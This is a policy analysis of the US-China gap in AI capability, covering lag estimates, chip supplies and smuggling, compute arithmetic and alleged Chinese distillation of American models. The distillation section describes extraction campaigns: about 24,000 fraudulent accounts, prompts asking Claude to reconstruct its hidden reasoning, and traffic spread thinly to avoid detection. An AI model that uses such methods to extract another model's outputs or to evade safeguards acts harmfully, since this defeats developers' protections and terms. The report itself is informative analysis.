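If speakers chose their numbers to win the argument over chips, supporters of the controls would give long lags, to show that the policy works, and opponents would give short ones. Huang fits this pattern, but Sacks and Chhabra do not. They gave the same range of six to nine months in the same summer. Chhabra wants tighter controls, whereas Sacks has defended the administration against people who want a harder line. (Sacks nevertheless calls himself "a China hawk", as Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David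 Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reports.)

The pattern fails partly because a short lead is useful to almost every side in Washington. Sacks can argue that the lead is too short to risk regulation, McGuire that hospitals and banks must hurry, and Huang that the controls have achieved little. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, benefit commercially when customers believe that their models are well ahead, because they charge more than their Chinese competitors.

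The agreement around six to nine months is also weaker evidence than the number of speakers suggests. Epoch's average of seven months was widely known by 2026, and some speakers may have been repeating it with a margin on either side, which would add nothing to Epoch's measurement. Baker's answer is a little more informative because she called it her best guess and it was lower than Chhabra's, which she had just heard.

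### Think-tank estimates

Think tanks' estimates vary even more. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in July 2026 that K3 had reduced the gap to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). That fits the Artificial Analysis index, on which K3 was five to seven weeks behind, but not the ECI. Three months earlier, Kyle Chan had told a House committee that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that V4 was not evidence that the gap was shrinking, and that the gap might be widening. Yet in the same month, Stanford's AI Index reported that China had "nearly erased" the American lead (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*).

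The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* puts China's lag at a consistent few months since early 2025 and attributes this consistency to distillation. Epoch's index shows a much less regular lag, which more than doubled between the summer and the end of 2025, then fell by almost half by July 2026.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the broadest range, putting Chinese systems roughly 3 to 12 months behind the American frontier over the previous two years. Epoch's range for 2023 to 2025 is similar, at 4 to 14 months, and its 14-month figure dates from May 2024, just before the period CNAS covers. Almost every estimate above falls within the CNAS range, so the range doesn't show which of them is right.

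CNAS wants tighter export controls, but its argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap. It argues that basing policy on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A Chinese model that can carry out a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. CNAS would rather have the government set goals such as keeping Chinese AI from reaching a particular level of hacking ability by 2028. Policymakers can't tell from a lag in months whether they have met such a goal.

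*Red Lines* cites Tang's remark about a widening gap, along with Chinese developers' complaints about chip shortages, as a sign that the controls have worked as intended. But in the translated speech, the reason Tang gave was that American models were closed. He may well have thought that chips mattered too, but this remark was a warning against judging the gap by open models alone.

### What insiders can know

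Employees of a developer know how good its next model is. The host of the Stanford podcast mentioned that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a stronger unreleased model, so Baker could have known about progress that no public index yet included. But she could not test Moonshot's unreleased models, and Lin could not test OpenAI's, so an insider's estimate still includes a guess about the other country. Governments may know more through intelligence work, but when Sacks explained his estimate in January 2025, he used a public release date.

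An estimate is much easier to check if it includes a named model rather than only a number. DeepSeek compared V4 with Opus 4.5 in an internal test, and UK AISI later matched V4 to the same model on short security tasks. Both tests showed a lag of about five months, though they measured different skills. Chhabra did not name the models behind his estimate of six to nine months, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether he was counting from internal use, from release or from Epoch's average.

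Insiders have the greatest advantage when predicting the future gap, because they know how much computing power they will have and how they plan to use it. Lin said in Beijing that serving customers already took up most of Alibaba's computing power, while American companies put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models. If he was right, Qwen would improve more slowly than its existing scores suggested.

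## Chip supplies and training compute

The export controls restrict chips, so they can widen the gap between models only by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power. Chinese developers have far less. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Chinese models are about half a year behind on most tests, but a shortage of this size would put them one to two years behind if compute alone determined model quality.

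### How much computing power each country has

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. The unit ignores memory, software and the links between chips. It therefore overstates Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is much less mature.

The shares of 10% and 72% come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data. China's share includes the chips it makes itself, but not American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

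Epoch's estimates of legal imports, domestic production and smuggling add up to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. The Chinese government's figure, in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), is 1.59 million petaflops, or about 1.6 million H100s at roughly one petaflop (10^15 operations a second) each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.7 million, but this includes an allowance for Western cloud services. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on Chinese AI companies' computing needs, is 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guesswork.

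According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. That was almost as much computing power as all of China had.

The newest estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on the institute's study, puts the computing power available to China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, including about a million rented abroad. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% coming from American-designed chips.

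China is much less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. That is an American advantage of a little over two to one, compared with about seven to one in chips.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as fast on average, so Huawei's output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

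The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted from export to China since December 2024. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. About 430,000 others use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and about 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

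Other Chinese companies add to this supply. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts that all Chinese vendors will ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, and puts their world market share at about 13%. A share based on chip numbers or sales overstates China's share of computing power because Chinese chips are less powerful. Even so, Huawei can sell everything it makes. In September it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026: *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

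The shortage is visible in the size of Chinese data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. From this they estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. At that size, it is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

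### Legal imports, smuggling and renting

China can still get American chips legally in some cases. Before Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, but the chip is so slow that this added only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. After Washington allowed sales again in July, Beijing restricted H20 imports. Sales of the faster H200 could matter much more. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

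Smuggled chips have probably given China more computing power than the H20 has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Most are from two cases: servers worth $2.5 billion that employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted, and chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch assumes that such reports cover about a quarter of all smuggling, which would bring the total to 1.1 million. It then lowers this to about 530,000 to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

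Combining the two methods, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Epoch's estimate can be compared with two later figures for restricted Nvidia chips in China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts their value at $10 billion, which would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China. At OpenAI's ratio of 1.7 million H100-equivalents to 1.9 gigawatts, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million. That is twice Epoch's central estimate, but the *No Red Flags* figure includes chips that arrived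 in 2026.

Renting is the hardest source of computing power to measure. Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and they may not tell the US government either, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* In August 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security was still working out how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

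| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Period | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of the H20 | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Through 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chips made by Huawei | 880,000 | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | 2026 | Institute for Progress |

The institute expected the rented total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast now looks too high, because it came out three weeks before the new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Nvidia has also set its cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

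### The allegation about Kimi K3

In a post on 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused Moonshot AI of using banned chips and of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to Chiacu of Reuters, he said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell generation, and had used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models."

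Two later accounts omitted Kratsios's "likely." Quartz (2026) wrote that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of acquiring the chips to build K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Tom's Hardware covered a separate report, based on an unnamed source, that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips.

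Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Moonshot does not appear to have answered the claim about chips since. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the separate accusation of distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Schwartz reported in The Information that the Bureau of Industry and Security had opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips.

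If Moonshot did use the chips, how it got them matters legally. A supplier needed a licence to sell it such servers, even abroad, but renting time on them was generally legal in July 2026. Kratsios alleged both that Moonshot had acquired servers and that it had accessed chips in Thailand, so the allegation may cover both buying and renting.

In February 2026, a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, but did not explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment (ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*).

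### Training compute of comparable models

Analysts can estimate training compute fairly well for most open-weight models. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. DeepSeek disclosed that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. American companies rarely publish these numbers for their closed models, so analysts rely on clues such as prices, speed and the size of data centres. Epoch AI therefore labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative".

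| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 138.7 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | May 2025 | 141.8 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident |
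| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 139.6 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely |

Chinese developers matched the scores of US models with much less training compute. The May update of R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Sonnet's release, with about an eighth of the compute. The original R1 scored slightly higher than Grok 3, which came out a month later and used almost 90 times as much compute.

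GPT-5 was trained with about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 was also more capable, scoring five points higher, but each model was close to the best its country had at the time. The Institute for Progress also estimates that the American advantage in training compute is about 16-fold, though it may have used the same figures.

### The lag that compute alone implies

Suppose capability depended only on training compute. If the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year and the follower has 1/k of it, the follower reaches the leader's present level of compute after t years, where g^t = k. The lag is therefore

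t = ln k / ln g.

Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, according to a wiki page that summarises Epoch's research (*Compute & Hardware*). The figures above show a similar rate for the largest models, with a 24-fold rise in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or almost fourfold a year. With k = 16 and g = 5, the predicted lag is 2.77 / 1.61 = 1.72 years, or about 21 months. With g = 4, it is 24 months, but K2 Thinking trailed American models by only about seven months.

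The mismatch is even larger when actual models are compared. GPT-4 came two and a half years before K2 Thinking and used five times as much training compute, but K2 Thinking scored 19 points higher. Most of the improvement since GPT-4 must therefore have come from something other than larger training runs.

One such source is better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations. *Compute & Hardware* gives Epoch's estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. If Chinese developers get every improvement as soon as American ones do, the formula becomes

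t = ln k / (ln g + ln 2.8).

The lag falls to about 13 months because the leader now progresses faster, so a given shortage of compute sets the follower back by less time.

| American advantage (k) | Based on | Compute alone | With shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Shares of world computing power | 15–17 months | 9–10 months |
| 16 | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 21–24 months | 13–14 months |
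| 119 | Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 36–41 months | 22–24 months |

Every lag in the table is longer than the usual estimates of the gap. For a 16-fold shortage to produce a lag of only 6.5 months, Chinese developers would have to get almost four times as much out of each operation as American developers do at the same date.

### What could explain the shorter lag

The 16-fold advantage may be wrong, because Epoch marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative. If GPT-5 took a third as much compute as Epoch estimates, the predicted lag with shared algorithms falls to 7.5 months, leaving almost no discrepancy to explain. If it took three times as much, the lag rises to more than 17 months.

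Chinese developers may also have more efficient methods. At almost the same training compute, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 5.6 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out 11 days later. That difference equals nearly five months of American progress. But gpt-oss-120b was a small, cheap model that OpenAI gave away, so it is a poor guide to the company's best methods. Chinese engineers have a strong reason to save compute because it is scarce, while American developers can waste some if that gets a model out sooner.

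A follower can also copy the ideas that worked for the leader and skip many of the experiments that failed. If it trains on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, it benefits from compute that an American company paid for and that Epoch's figure for the Chinese model does not include. Distillation could therefore account for much of the missing factor of four, and the Institute for Progress considers it a key reason for the short lag.

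The explanation that most undermines the formula is that capability depends only loosely on training compute. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the United States a week apart, and Grok 3 scored about three points lower despite using more than ten times as much compute. A tenfold compute advantage therefore does not guarantee a better model, let alone a lead of a particular length over China.

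National totals also don't show how much one developer can train. The Horinger data centre could complete a 10^26-operation training run in 14 days at peak speed, or four to six weeks at realistic efficiency. It could have trained K2 Thinking in one or two days. China therefore has enough chips for several very large training runs, but they are spread across many companies, most are busy with other work, and some are poorly suited to training. The same is true to a lesser extent in the United States, where Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier developers.

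These explanations can all be partly true, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. But the calculation shows that a six-month lag is compatible with a severe chip shortage.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, before DeepSeek was famous abroad, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In May 2026 he was still telling investors that a lack of resources was China's biggest disadvantage. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes how specific he was in the leaked transcript about Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's own computing infrastructure.

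Chinese companies' actions are stronger evidence of a chip shortage than their complaints, which may help them raise money. Moonshot ran out of capacity soon after launching K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list, according to Tom's Hardware. It reportedly serves the model on H20s. Tom's Hardware also cited an unnamed source who said Chinese chips were backordered by several months. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Some of that premium pays for the smugglers' risk, but buyers would not pay it if they could get equally good chips at home.

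Chinese chips are also harder to use. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served users mostly on Western hardware. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years.

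The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips (Fortune (2026)). Tech Buzz China still considers it an open question whether Meituan's claims are technically plausible. If the claim is true, it shows that a large training run on Chinese hardware is possible, but not that it is cheap or that many companies could do the same.

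### What else computing power affects

The score of a country's best model reflects only part of what its chips can do. Developers use much of their computing power for experiments. OpenAI divided its capacity roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. By the end of the year it had about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, more than ten times the capacity of the entire Horinger site. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A developer with a tenth as many chips can test far fewer ideas and will find fewer improvements that nobody else has published. The effect on its models may take a year or more to appear, especially if it can copy others in the meantime.

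Chip supplies also limit how many customers Chinese AI companies can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices account for some of the difference. Releasing a model's weights eases this limit because companies elsewhere can run the model on their own hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's advantage in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread this way. Moonshot can thus reach users it lacks the chips to serve, though other companies then pay the running costs and collect much of the revenue.

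The number of AI agents a country can run matters more as models take on longer tasks. An agent that works on a program for hours needs chips for all of that time. If two countries had equally good and efficient models but one had seven times as many chips, that country could run seven times as many agents to write software, look for security flaws or do AI research.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power and could use it to transform its economy. The first prediction was wrong on the ECI, where China ended the year about nine months behind. The prediction about computing power does not depend on the first, because total computing power determines how much work a country can get from its models, even if its rival's models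 are equally good.

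## Chinese developers' use of American models' outputs

Distillation is American officials' main explanation for how Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with so few chips. There is good evidence that several Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. The evidence on how much this helped them is much weaker, and nobody appears to have estimated how many months of Chinese progress came from it.

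### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions and tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and keeps the best answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers word by word, as it would with any other text. The term used to refer more narrowly to the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to possible outputs. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of closed models can't do this, because they see only the text, not the probabilities.

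A model learns more from another model's reasoning than from its final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the outputs of three American models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama solved 0.8% before this training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the American models' reasoning. On MATH, a harder benchmark, it solved 11% after training on final answers and only 12% to 16% after training on reasoning. Part of the jump on GSM8K probably came from learning to write answers in the expected form, since a score below 1% is very low even for a small model. The experiment is also weak evidence about leading Chinese models, which can already do school mathematics.

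American developers now hide most of this reasoning from customers, so a distiller has to prompt the model for it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step.

The American developer has already paid to train the teacher model, and training another model on its outputs takes little computing power. Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on 400 billion tokens takes about 6 × 37 billion × 400 billion, or 9 × 10^22, operations. That is less than 3% of V3's original training, and a thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do it in under three days.

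### What it can and cannot replace

Distillation helps most at the start of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. The developer gives the model worked examples to imitate, typically about a million, as Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today*. Outputs from a stronger model can replace examples that the developer would otherwise write or generate itself. Lambert expects the largest benefit when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark. Developers can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or grade their own model's work.

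Training on American models' outputs can't replace most of a model's original training on trillions of words. It also can't replace the main part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes and failures. The model has to generate those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power at this stage.

Distilling a stronger model doesn't always help. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model made the student worse, and Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. The blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly calls distilled data a fantastic way to start training a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

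### Law and ordinary practice

Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The dispute is therefore mainly about breach of contract and the use of false accounts, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called Chinese distillation of American models theft of intellectual property. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

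### The evidence for large-scale distillation

The easiest evidence to check comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that distillation is a normal method in China, but they don't show that the country's best models depend on it.

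In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, compiles the figures.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
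|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agent work, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it linked some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

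This is fairly strong evidence, because Anthropic could see the requests and described how it identified the senders. But Anthropic has not published the records, it competes with these companies, and it supports the export controls. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Individual accounts were easy to overlook because Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges were spread over 45 days and almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 26 a day for each account, no more than a busy customer might send.

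In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Mahmood cites the memo in written testimony.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer learned. Lambert thinks that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had a negligible effect at most on its next model, but that the larger totals for MiniMax and Moonshot could have meaningfully improved post-training. Anthropic's counts also include only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

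In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies accused DeepSeek of organised campaigns against four American model families since late 2024. They said Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also noted that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

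The agencies went further and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. Dates, methods and lists of targeted models don't establish that the companies' models depend so heavily on distillation. The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The White House has offered less detail. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, its technology chief, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had "information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models by entities based mainly in China. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. He was concerned that they appear to perform comparably on "select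 benchmarks", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If he is right, distillation narrows the gap on those benchmarks more than the gap in actual ability.

In his July post about Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand, Kratsios also wrote that the government had information that the company distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). It is unclear from the post how much Fable could have contributed. Fable 5 had been public for only five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and Lambert thinks it probably came out too late to affect K3. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a developer can start collecting outputs within a day, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs late in K3's development, but older Claude models had much more time to influence K3.

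In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published the newest official report, which concludes that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees received classified briefings, which may contain better evidence. But the companies that gave them documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor, a coding tool), and the investigation was mainly about why American businesses use Chinese models. The committees also drew on the September advisory, and SCSP drew on Anthropic's figures, so the agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it seems.

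### Chinese replies and other dissent

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation about K3. In CSET's translation, it said that the United States had no actual evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. The timing argument is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable, but a developer can still distil American models from the previous year.

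The Chinese embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*, and in September it dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

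American developers also build on Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent ones whose products use Chinese open models, but the Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a figure for distillation's contribution.

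### Indirect signs

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that Kimi K3 often introduces itself as Claude. This is decent evidence that its training data included Claude's outputs. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict another model's outputs picks up phrases that recur in them, and he thinks the effect comes from distilled reasoning. But the internet and shared collections of training data also contain many conversations with Claude, so a model could pick up the habit even if its developer never sent Claude a request. Even if Moonshot did distil Claude, the habit doesn't show how much this improved Kimi K3's abilities.

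McGuire also sees linguistic similarities between K3 and Fable. These are weaker evidence, because Fable presumably shares much of its style with older Claude models. K3 could have picked up that style from the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, months before Fable came out, or from public text.

A third sign is that Chinese models do well on familiar public benchmarks and worse on held-out or unusual tests. The Decoder suggests that K3 did poorly in computer security because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. The government testers switched those safeguards off, which revealed abilities in the American models that a distiller could hardly have copied.

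However, K3 was also far behind on Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, and safeguards against hacking don't block mathematics. K3's uneven results could also be due to tuning to public benchmarks or weakness at long tasks, the two explanations for DeepSeek V4's. The House committees also cite an American developer's finding from September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If that is correct, Z.ai gained within five months a skill that American companies had tried hard to withhold. Z.ai may have got around the safeguards, but it is at least as likely that the skill came from its own training.

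The timing of Chinese progress does not match the alleged distillation campaigns well. The agencies say Moonshot's campaign began in mid-2025 and Alibaba's and StepFun's in late 2025, but the Chinese lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index more than doubled in the second half of that year and did not fall until 2026. Distillation may have taken time to reduce the lag, or the lag might have grown even more without it.

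Other causes could also explain the progress of 2026. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot's experiments found that one change to the connections between a model's layers saved 20% of training compute, and Moonshot later used that change in K3. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, that saving equals nearly two months of growth. Developers can also reproduce their rivals' methods without copying any model's outputs, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats as a separate way of keeping up.

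### How many months distillation is worth

Reliably measuring how much American outputs improve a Chinese model would require training the same model twice, with and without them. No Chinese developer appears to have published such a comparison for a leading model. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation, and Lambert doubted in February that the effect of distillation would be easy to measure as a time gap.

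The compute figures put only a loose upper limit on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. With shared algorithms, the 16-fold American compute advantage implied a lag of 13 to 14 months, but the actual lag was seven. If distillation explained the whole difference, it shortened the lag by six or seven months. It probably explains less, given the other possible causes and the uncertainty about GPT-5's training compute.

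The closest thing to a natural test began in autumn 2026, as American companies improved their defences. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards had apparently delayed it by a month or two at most. This is one anonymous account of one model, and stronger safeguards might cause longer delays.

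The same report suggests that losing chips would hurt more. The new rule on overseas data centres could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The comparison is not quite fair, because Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, while the safeguards have only made distillation harder.

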